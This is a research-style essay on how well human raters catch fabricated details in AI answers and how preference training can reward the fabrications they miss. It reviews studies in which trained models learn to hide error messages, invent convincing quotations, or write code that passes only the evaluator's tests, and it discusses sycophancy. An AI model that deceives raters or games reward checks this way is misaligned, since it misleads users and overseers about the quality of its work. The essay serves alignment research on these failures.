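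$$F_{\text{response}} = 1-0.9975^{20}\approx 0.05, \qquad H_{\text{response}} = 1-0.59\times0.9975^{19}\approx 0.44$$

A single rater with the same false-alarm rate for whole responses would catch 25%. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same claims, so the gain from using more than one would be smaller. If the raters had only said "this response contains an error", nobody could tell whether they meant the same error.

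Detection studies probably work best when raters first give one verdict on the whole output, then a verdict and a confidence rating for each claim. Comparing the overall verdict with the claim verdicts shows how much raters miss when nobody directs their attention. Judging claims separately can hide errors such as a contradiction between two paragraphs, so raters should also have a place to report problems that don't appear in any single claim.

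### The missing length experiment

No study discussed here has put the same fabricated detail into texts of different lengths and measured how often people find it. Friedman and colleagues recommend using texts of 50, 100 and 150 words that all contain the same information. That would test whether wordiness makes an error harder to find, but not how having more claims to check affects detection.

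A fuller experiment could start with two versions of a five-claim passage about Glover Teixeira, one with the correct citizenship year and the other with 2023. The researcher would then lengthen each version either by adding verified claims, for totals of 10, 20 and 40, or by adding words but no new claims to reach the same lengths. Each rater would see one passage, and the position of the citizenship sentence would vary.

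Half the raters would get a fixed total time, and the other half a fixed time per claim. Any fall in the second group's AUC as claims are added can be compared with the predictions in the table above. If the AUC fell further in the first group, the difference would show how much having less time per claim reduces detection. If raters trusted wordier versions of the same five claims more, whether or not those versions contained the error, that would be the credibility effect that Steyvers and colleagues found.

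If raters kept their false alarms on clean responses at 5%, the model predicts that increasing the number of claims from 5 to 20 would lower the hit rate from 40% to 25%. The experiment would need about 150 independent judgments of the fabricated version at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Using many different passages would reduce the risk that one unusually easy-to-spot error determines the result.

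## Telling missed errors from preferences for style

A rater who prefers the Teixeira biography with the wrong citizenship year may have missed the error, or noticed it but cared more that the biography covered more of his fights. The preference label is the same in both cases. Search results might change the choice of a rater who missed the error, but one who noticed it would need different instructions.

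### A weighted choice

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score. To see what goes into a preference, we can split the difference between two scores into parts:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2)=\sigma\big(w_A\,\Delta A+w_D\,\Delta D+w_C\,\Delta C+w_L\,\Delta L\big)$$

$\Delta A$ is how much more accurate answer 1 seems to the rater than answer 2. The other terms are the differences in detail, confidence of tone and length, and each weight $w$ is how much the rater cares about that quality.

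Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models. An AI judge scored every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. For a user with average tastes and a typical prompt, the fitted model gives these win rates when two answers are otherwise alike:

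| Difference between the answers | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

The judge's instructions reserve scores of 6 and 7 for answers with a minor error or an unsupported claim, so the first row is the closest match to a single fabricated detail. According to the fitted weights, an answer that scores 7 would beat a perfect one slightly more than half the time if it were one standard deviation longer.

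### Why votes can't separate the two explanations

The formula uses accuracy as the rater perceives it, but a researcher has only truth labels or a judge's scores. If the rater perceives a fraction $\lambda$ of the real difference in accuracy, the accuracy term becomes $w_A\lambda$ times that difference, so the votes depend only on the product $w_A\lambda$. A rater who perceives a fifth of the difference and gives it a weight of 2 votes like one who perceives all of it and gives it a weight of 0.4. Fradkin and colleagues have a similar problem with their model, in which the vote depends only on the product of a user's accuracy weight and the loss from inaccuracy. They set the average weight to 1 by convention.

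A single fabrication is usually either noticed or missed, which makes the problem easier to picture. If two answers are equally appealing and a rater who misses the error picks at random, every row of this table produces the 57% win rate above:

| Errors noticed | Accurate answer chosen after noticing |
|---|---|
| 14% | 100% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 57% |

The first rater cares about nothing but accuracy and misses most errors. The last sees every error and barely minds.

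Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but users who never notice errors would vote the same way. The researchers also found that accuracy mattered less on the kinds of prompts that get long, heavily formatted answers. People may care less about accuracy on those prompts, or errors may be harder to find in long answers.

Pairs in which the inaccurate answer has a much more appealing style could, in principle, help distinguish missed errors from style preferences. A rater who notices 14% of errors and always rejects answers that contain them will choose the accurate answer at least 14% of the time, however appealing the other one is. A rater who notices every error but barely minds them may almost always choose the inaccurate answer if its style is appealing enough. But a group of raters who differ in how much they care about style could produce a pattern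 similar to the first rater's, so this is weak evidence.

### An experiment that can

The better approach is to show the same pairs to separate groups of raters. One group says which answer is more accurate, and another says which is better. A third also says which is better, but with the error pointed out and the evidence attached. A fourth group, which sees the pair with the error corrected, is worth adding because its choices show which answer raters prefer when accuracy doesn't differ.

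Let $P_{\text{told}}$ be the share who choose the honest answer when the error is pointed out, and $P_{\text{fixed}}$ the share who choose it when the error has been corrected. If raters treat a missed fabrication as a true claim, and they notice a share $q$ of the errors without help, the share who choose the honest answer in the ordinary condition is

$$P_{\text{ordinary}}=q\,P_{\text{told}}+(1-q)\,P_{\text{fixed}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{P_{\text{ordinary}}-P_{\text{fixed}}}{P_{\text{told}}-P_{\text{fixed}}}$$

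Here is an invented set of results for the Teixeira biographies:

| Condition | Chose the honest biography |
|---|---|
| Which is better? (error corrected) | 40% |
| Which is better? (error present) | 46% |
| Which is better? (error pointed out) | 70% |
| Which is more accurate? (error present) | 65% |

These raters noticed 20% of the errors while judging which biography was better. When they knew about the error, 30% still preferred the biography that contained it. They answered the accuracy question correctly 65% of the time. If those who missed an error guessed at random, the raters noticed 30% of the errors when they were looking for them. They therefore missed some errors in the ordinary condition because they weren't looking for them.

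Noticing every error would improve these raters' choices more than changing their tastes would. If they noticed every error but kept their present tastes, 70% would choose the honest biography, compared with 52% if they noticed no more errors than they do now but always rejected a biography when they saw one.

Pointing out an error may make raters care about it more than they normally would. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores followed errors more closely when raters had just checked the same outputs for errors. This effect would raise $P_{\text{told}}$ and make $q$ too low. Attaching notes to both answers, including notes that confirm true details, would make the error stand out less.

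A researcher who only wants to measure detection can try telling raters how much weight to give correctness. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators had to put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Someone who follows that rule and still picks the fabricated answer has missed the error or misjudged it. Those annotators also had a reference answer, which a study of unaided detection would have to leave out. OpenAI's instructions for ranking InstructGPT's outputs put helpfulness first, so ranking a fabricated answer higher doesn't show that a rater missed or misjudged the error.

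### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment on whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find. They had five language models produce 1,500 outputs, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers told the second group to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also labelled 300 of the outputs themselves for each type of error.

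| Hidden instruction on tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The first two columns of figures are the shares of outputs that the crowd and the researchers marked as containing a factual error. The last column, calculated from them, is the largest share of faulty outputs the crowd could have caught, since it assumes that every output the crowd marked contained an error. The crowd caught at most about a tenth of the faulty authoritative outputs. These maximums are rough because the crowd's figures come from the full set and the researchers' from the subset. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased.

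Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). This doesn't prove that people reward an assertive tone. Good answers may strike people as more assertive, and besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

Tone matters much less in the newer Arena votes. With accuracy, length and other features held equal, the average user in Fradkin and colleagues' study would choose an answer with tentative wording about 47.5% of the time over one that was neither tentative nor assertive. An assertive answer would win about 49% of the time against the same alternative. Individual preferences varied considerably in both directions. Much of the older correlation may therefore come from other qualities that assertive answers tended to have in 2023.

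### A higher threshold or lower sensitivity?

The crowd marked fewer authoritative outputs although more of them contained errors. Raters may need stronger suspicion before they contradict a confident text, or the confident tone may make true and false claims harder to tell apart. The published rates fit both explanations. Suppose the crowd's d′ was 1 for outputs with no instruction on tone:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
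|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 14% | 1.9% | 1 |
| Authoritative, if only the threshold changed | 7% | 0.7% | 1 |
| Authoritative, if only sensitivity changed | 3% | 1.9% | 0.24 |

Both authoritative rows imply that the crowd would mark 2.2% of outputs, which matches the observed rate. The rows differ in their false alarms, which fall only if the threshold rises.

Comparing the crowd's verdict with the researchers' label for each output would give the missing rates, but the sample is too small to tell missed errors from preferences for style. If the 300 labelled outputs were divided evenly among the five versions of the instructions, about 60 had an authoritative tone, and about 15 of those contained a factual error. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 1.9% from one of 0.7% would take about 1,400 judgments of accurate outputs in each tone.

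A new experiment could be much more efficient if it asked raters how confident they are and compared AUCs. It should use the same claims in both tones, with a true and a false version of each. Hosking and colleagues' cautious outputs were usually shorter and made fewer factual claims, so tone wasn't the only thing that varied.

### The same answers under two questions

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used a design close to the one above, but without the condition that points out the errors. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and the researchers corrected the answers by hand. The major errors were obvious. For example, an answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

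Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, first chose the better answer in each pair. In another round, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Twenty "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, also judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table compares short answers (about 50 words) and shows win rates calculated from the Elo ratings.

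| | Crowd: accuracy | Crowd: overall | Experts: accuracy | Experts: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 963 | 970 | 1040 | 1029 |
| Several major errors | 955 | 937 | 787 | 832 |
| Implied win rate of the correct answer | 51% | 55% | 81% | 76% |

If the crowd had noticed the errors but cared more about style, the correct answers should have done much better on the accuracy question than overall. They did no better, so a low weight on accuracy can't be the main explanation. Doubting Floga takes little knowledge of stress, which points to careless reading more than a lack of knowledge. The interface made people wait 20 seconds before answering, but it couldn't ensure that they spent the time reading.

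Length did sway the crowd's overall choices. Answers of about 100 words with several major errors scored 1025 with the crowd, which implies that they would beat the correct short answers 58% of the time. The experts' ratings instead imply that the correct short answers would win 69% of the time.

The win rates are imprecise because people often declared ties, which pull Elo ratings closer together, and because the experts' 200 comparisons were spread over 66 possible pairings of answer types. The difference between experts and crowd is large enough to take seriously, but the five-point difference between the experts' two questions is too small.

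### Citations as a cue

A rater who doesn't open a citation can see only that it is there. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AI models that search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, an automated procedure matched each claim to the page it cited and judged whether the page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. They then added the number of claims in each category to a Bradley–Terry model.

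Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning to about the same degree (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues found that models with irrelevant citations sometimes made up the connection to the source or subtly misrepresented its content, so some of these citations are themselves fabricated details.

We can't tell from the votes whether users believed the irrelevant citations or merely liked having links to follow. The study is also correlational, so answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested belief more directly by showing people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were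 random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, but participants chose whether to check, and some may have done so because they already had doubts.

In the choice model, a citation can raise an answer's score because raters like citations, because it makes the answer seem more accurate, or both. To separate these effects, researchers could add irrelevant citations to one of two identical answers, then ask one group of raters which answer is more accurate and another group which is better.

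### The errors people remember noticing

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they recognise hallucinations. About two-thirds said they had encountered one. Of those, 58% described poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

"Poor content quality" seems to cover answers people found inconsistent or wrong as well as badly written ones. People can also describe only the hallucinations they caught. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how most fabrications look, but it does suggest what gives away the ones people catch. A biography that is fluent, consistent and wrong about one year has none of those signs, so it is reasonable that a further 14% of respondents weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

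### When style is good evidence

Judging accuracy partly by style may be reasonable. If the models that write clear, well-organised answers also get more facts right, style is evidence of accuracy, and raters can assess it much faster than they can check forty facts.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, offer some support for this view. They analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site similar to Arena. In their fullest model, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, and more varied vocabulary raised them by 17%. Removing the influence of these preferences from the ranking of AI models did not bring it closer to independent tests of capability, as it should have if the preferences were pure bias. The ranking's correlation with a broad capability index fell from 0.72 before any adjustment to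 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language.

The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance, and capability tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding more than whether a biography has the right dates. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from evidence of quality requires an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

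The value of a cue also depends on the outputs. Suppose reading the claims gives a rater a d′ of 0.5, and style alone would give 0.8 because careless-looking answers really do contain more errors. If the two sources of evidence are independent, a rater who combines them in the best way has a d′ of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.8^2}\approx 0.94$$

That is enough to choose the accurate answer in 75% of pairs, compared with 64% from reading alone. If fabricated and accurate answers become equally polished but the rater keeps judging as before, the style part of the judgment only adds noise, and d′ falls to $0.5^2/0.94\approx 0.27$. The rater then gets 57% of pairs right and would do better to ignore style.

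Tests that plant errors in outputs of matched style deliberately prevent raters from using style to judge accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' study, style could mislead raters. The researchers found factual errors in twice as many authoritative outputs as cautious ones, so anyone who took an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

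## Estimating the limit on honesty training from preferences

Preference training depends only on how often each kind of answer wins, regardless of whether raters missed an error or liked the answer despite it. A short calculation gives the share of fabrications that raters must notice for the honest answer to win more often.

### The break-even detection rate

Suppose a model has no reliable information about when Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. It can write a biography that leaves the date out or one with a made-up date. A rater comparing the two notices the fabrication with probability $q$ and then chooses the honest biography. A rater who doesn't notice it chooses the fabricated one with probability $s$, which is above 0.5 if raters like specific details. The honest biography wins with probability

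$$P = q+(1-q)(1-s) = 1-s(1-q)$$

This is more than half only if

$$q > \frac{s-0.5}{s}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even detection rate. Below it, training on these preferences favours the made-up date.

| Raters who miss the error and choose the fabricated answer (s) | Break-even detection rate | Honest answer wins if raters notice 20% | Honest answer wins if raters notice 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
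| 50% | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| 60% | 17% | 52% | 70% |
| 70% | 29% | 44% | 65% |
| 80% | 38% | 36% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

In the first row, by contrast, the model knows the date and the choice is between "2020" and "2023". The two answers are equally specific, so any detection pushes training in the right direction. The break-even rate matters when the honest alternative is an omission or an admission of ignorance, which looks less helpful. Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for such pairs. As a rough guide, in the model fitted to the Arena votes, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has a 60% win rate, which would put the break-even rate at 17%.

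The formula can set the break-even detection rate too low in two ways. First, it assumes that everyone who notices a fabrication rejects the answer. If only a share $h$ of them do, the break-even rate becomes $(s-0.5)/(h+s-1)$. In the invented results for the Teixeira biographies, $h$ was 0.7 and $s$ was 0.6, so raters would have to notice 33% of the errors, but they noticed only 20%. If $h$ is 0.5 or less, no detection rate is high enough.

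The formula also leaves out false alarms. With $s$ at 0.7, the break-even rate rises from 29% to 42% if raters wrongly flag something in 20% of honest answers and choose the answer they find more appealing when they have flagged both or neither. A warning that makes raters flag more honest answers as well as more fabricated ones may therefore do little for training.

Longer answers can shift a rater from favoring the honest answer to favoring the one with a fabrication. The rater from the calculations on length has a d′ of 2 for a single claim and keeps false alarms on clean responses at 5%. With $s$ at 0.7, the honest answer wins 56% of this rater's comparisons between five-claim answers, 50% at ten claims, 46% at twenty and 42% at forty.

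### How training magnifies a small lead

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores is the log-odds of the raters' choices, $\ln[P/(1-P)]$. With $s$ at 0.7, the honest answer leads by 0.62 if raters notice half the fabrications and trails by 0.24 if they notice a fifth. The ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so training multiplies the odds of the honest answer:

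$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the model starts out giving each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 1, it ends up matching the raters' split. A smaller $\beta$, meaning a weaker penalty for drift, magnifies the split.

| Fabrications noticed | Honest answer wins | Honest answers after training, β = 0.1 | Honest answers after training, β = 0.05 |
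|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 8% | 1% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 27% | 12% |
| 30% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 65% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

A rater panel that prefers the fabricated answer by a few points can thus produce a model that nearly always fabricates. Which answer the raters prefer determines whether training increases or decreases fabrication, and the size of their preference affects how far the change goes. These results are idealized, and real training usually stops well short of them.

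The result also depends on how often the model leaves the date out before training, because preference training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and raters noticing 20% of fabrications, a model that left the date out 90% of the time before training would do so 45% of the time afterwards, while one that started at 99.9% would fall only to 99%.

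Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how much the sign matters for a related fault, agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less on the rest.

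The same mathematics applies to fabricated details, although the experiment didn't involve them. Shapira and colleagues add that, under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction the averages predict. If some fabricated details are unusually attractive, honest answers may still lose even if they score higher on average.

### Why more votes don't help

Suppose each rater chooses an honest biography over one with a made-up date 44% of the time. A hundred comparisons estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points, and ten thousand estimate it to within 1. The extra data make the reward model more likely to score the biography with the made-up date higher.

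Majority voting makes the result worse, as it does on any item that most raters get wrong. With five independent raters, the honest biography wins 39% of the time, and with 101 it wins about 11%.

Pooling what raters notice works much better. If five raters each independently have a 20% chance of noticing the fabrication, at least one of them will notice it 67% of the time. If that rater can show the others the evidence before they choose, the honest biography wins 77% of comparisons. The gain would be smaller in practice because real raters tend to miss the same errors. Someone also has to check the flags to keep false alarms from spreading. But pooling could still shift the group's preference from the fabricated biography to the honest one, even if no rater gets better at noticing fabrications.

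The notes should identify a claim and the evidence against it, because raters' explanations of their choices are unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify each choice. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. One had picked a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

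### Random, undetectable and biased errors

Random error occurs when a rater misreads the screen or clicks the wrong button, whichever answer is better. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped this way, the honest answer's win rate becomes

$$P' = 0.5+(1-2\varepsilon)(P-0.5)$$

Flipping a fifth of the labels changes 65% to 59% and 44% to 46%. The lead shrinks but changes sign only if more than half the labels are wrong, and more data can make up for the weaker signal.

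Experiments support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising 25% of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%. Wu swapped up to half the labels in a public set of human preferences. With 30% swapped, the smaller of two reward models still predicted more than 61% of choices correctly, and its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%. The gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving with 16% of labels swapped.

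When raters choose between a right date and an equally plausible wrong one, and can't detect the error, they pick each half the time, so their choices give training no signal. When they choose between a wrong date and no date, and still can't detect the error, only the appeal of the extra detail influences their choice, so training rewards fabrication.

A reward model may not be neutral even when its training labels carry no signal. Swapping half the labels removed the signal from Wu's data, yet the reward model's scores correlated more strongly with answer length than before (0.39, up from 0.16). If longer answers contain more made-up details, a reward model like this would score them higher by default.

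Biased error pushes many raters the same way. Raters who believe the myth about swallowed gum will reject the true answer, and adding more raters who share that belief won't help. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't state it as true half the time. If somewhat more than half of the raters believe it, strong preference training could make the model state it as true nearly every time.

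Working conditions could also cause biased error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress may shift what raters reward. They show that such shifts average out if they are independent and centred on the raters' usual judgment, but that no amount of averaging removes them if they persistently go in one direction. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet.

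The damage from labeling errors depends on which pairs they affect as well as how many there are. When Wu swapped 30% of labels on the pairs with the smallest difference in score, it did nearly as much damage as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping 30% on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact. Two biographies that differ only in one subtle fabrication are likely to be a close pair, so mistakes about subtle errors could do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

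### Why an average detection rate misleads

Suppose raters catch 80% of obvious fabrications and 10% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The honest answer then wins 86% of comparisons with obvious fabrications but only 37% of those with subtle ones. Training would therefore favor subtle fabrications over honest answers, even though the average detection rate of 45% is well above the break-even rate of 29%.

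If the model starts out fabricating on 20% of prompts of each kind, and the reward model scores the two kinds separately, the formula gives these results:

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After weak training (β = 1) | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| After strong training (β = 0.1) | 0% | 98% | 49% |

Weak training reduced the share of answers containing a fabrication only from 20% to 17%. To raters, this would look like a threefold improvement, from 9% of answers to 3%, because the share of fabrications they catch would fall from 45% to 18%. After strong training, they would notice fabrications in 5% of answers, still fewer than before training, although the real rate had more than doubled.

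In this calculation, training removes the fabrications that raters catch and reinforces those they miss, whether or not the model has a goal of deceiving anyone. The picture-description experiment showed a milder form of this selection, even though it rewarded correct answers.

Developers who want to know whether preference training will help therefore need to estimate the detection rate and $s$ separately for each kind of fabrication, such as invented dates, citations and events, because a single average could hide the kinds that training makes worse.

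### When a guess might be right

A model that doesn't know a date for certain may still have a reasonable chance of guessing it. Let $g$ be the chance that the guess is right. Raters have no fabrication to notice in a right guess, so the biography without a date wins with probability $1-s+(1-g)sq$. If the reward model can't tell right guesses from wrong ones, training favours guessing whenever

$$g > 1-\frac{s-0.5}{sq}$$

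With $s$ at 0.7, raters who notice every fabrication teach the model to state a date only when it is more than 71% likely to be right. If raters notice half of the fabrications, that threshold falls to 43%. If they notice less than 29%, they teach the model to always state a date, however unlikely it is to be right.

Automatic tests create a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", admitting ignorance is never the best choice. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. Of the ten influential language model tests the paper reviews, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth used a 1–10 rubric that could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

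Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$g-(1-g)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $g$ exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) On this scale, raters who notice half of all fabrications act like an exam that deducts three-quarters of a point for a wrong answer, and raters below the break-even rate act like one that deducts nothing.

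Test designers already have the right answers, so they can fix their problem just by changing the scoring. Changing the scoring doesn't help raters who never notice that an answer is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training has reduced hallucinations, particularly conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the output should use only information in the prompt. These results show that preferences can teach some honesty. They are also consistent with a limit that varies with the kind of error, since raters can recognise many conspiracy theories and, on the prompt-only tasks, can check the output against the prompt.

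### Raters who see only part of the evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of training from raters with incomplete information. Each rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. Standard training then rewards results for looking good to the rater. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, because none of them contains the missing information.

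The main example is an AI assistant that installs two pieces of software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. When the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the assistant never having tried to install it. If the rater assigns too little probability to a hidden failure, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to behaving honestly exactly where the theory predicted. Raters face a similar problem with a made-up date in fluent prose, because nothing in the text indicates the error.

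The theory also predicts a less obvious fault. If the behaviour raters judge best differs from the behaviour that is truly best, the trained model must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice too much to prove that they are good, or both. Lang and colleagues compare the second fault to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next. A biography that surrounds every true but surprising fact with citations and justification would be similar.

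Training can only partly correct for what raters can't see. If raters can't tell whether a date should be 2020 or 2023, we can learn from their choices how much they value a plausible date, but not how much more they value a true date than a false one. In four simulated cases, a method that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard training found it in none. The method also needs an exact description of what the rater believes, which nobody has for real people.

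The one theoretical exception is a rater who knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly. Such a rater could give correct feedback without seeing anything. Real raters could get a little of this benefit if developers told them that most of the exact dates this model gives for little-known people are wrong. They would then have a reason to prefer the biography without a date, which would lower $s$. If $s$ fell below 0.5, there would be no break-even rate.

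The theory involves no human subjects and assumes that raters have fixed beliefs, so it can't say how large the problem is in practice.

### An experiment on convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the errors people missed in a model's output before and after its training. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

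The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the stories and once with a reward model that had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the full story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. Raters earned bonuses for correct verdicts.

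| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The first column shows miss rates, though the paper calls them "false positives". In all three cases, people approved more outputs even though correctness barely changed.

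Some of the misleading material was fabricated. The question-answering model also made up evidence before training, but people often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics. One evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

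### Lost sensitivity or a lower guard?

More misses could mean that the evaluators had become more trusting, or that right and wrong outputs had become harder to tell apart. The paper doesn't report how often evaluators rejected correct outputs, but its other figures are enough to calculate how that rate changed. Accepting a wrong output raises both approval and errors, while rejecting a correct one raises errors and lowers approval. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, the change in rejections of correct outputs is therefore half the difference between the rise in errors and the rise in approval.

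As a share of all outputs, wrong rejections fell by 1 point with the general reward, rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward and stayed level for programs. If evaluators had only become more trusting, wrong rejections should have fallen clearly in all three cases, so most of the effect must come from evaluators becoming less able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

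In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and people's miss rates rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards made the wrong outputs convincing, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The critique of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the story questions. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the story. The model in training received the story cut to about 480 tokens (word fragments), roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories contained too little information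 to answer the question.

A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They then corrected the set-up for the general reward by supplying the full stories to both models, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. The original training had left accuracy at about 50%, but the corrected training raised it from 49% to 72%. The result therefore reversed, with the model earning more reward by becoming more accurate.

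In a further run, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step therefore also made a difference, so their claim that these two problems fully explain the original pattern is too strong. The run does support their broader point that the original result is fragile.

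The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and ran no new human study. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that the length limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they didn't test whether fixing these problems changes the result. They also accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

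According to the critique, the original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information and can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, even though the code gave that model a shortened version. Readers couldn't have learned from the list how little information either model had.

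The reply reasonably describes an extreme case. A reward model without the story is like a rater who can never notice a made-up quotation, so $q$ is zero and only persuasive writing counts. The experiment then shows what training can do far below the break-even rate, and the human results show that the trained model can mislead even people who have the full story. The experiment doesn't establish the more alarming claim that ordinary preference training falls below that rate. The raters whose choices train commercial models usually know something about the subject and can often look things up.

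### Can reward models generalise?

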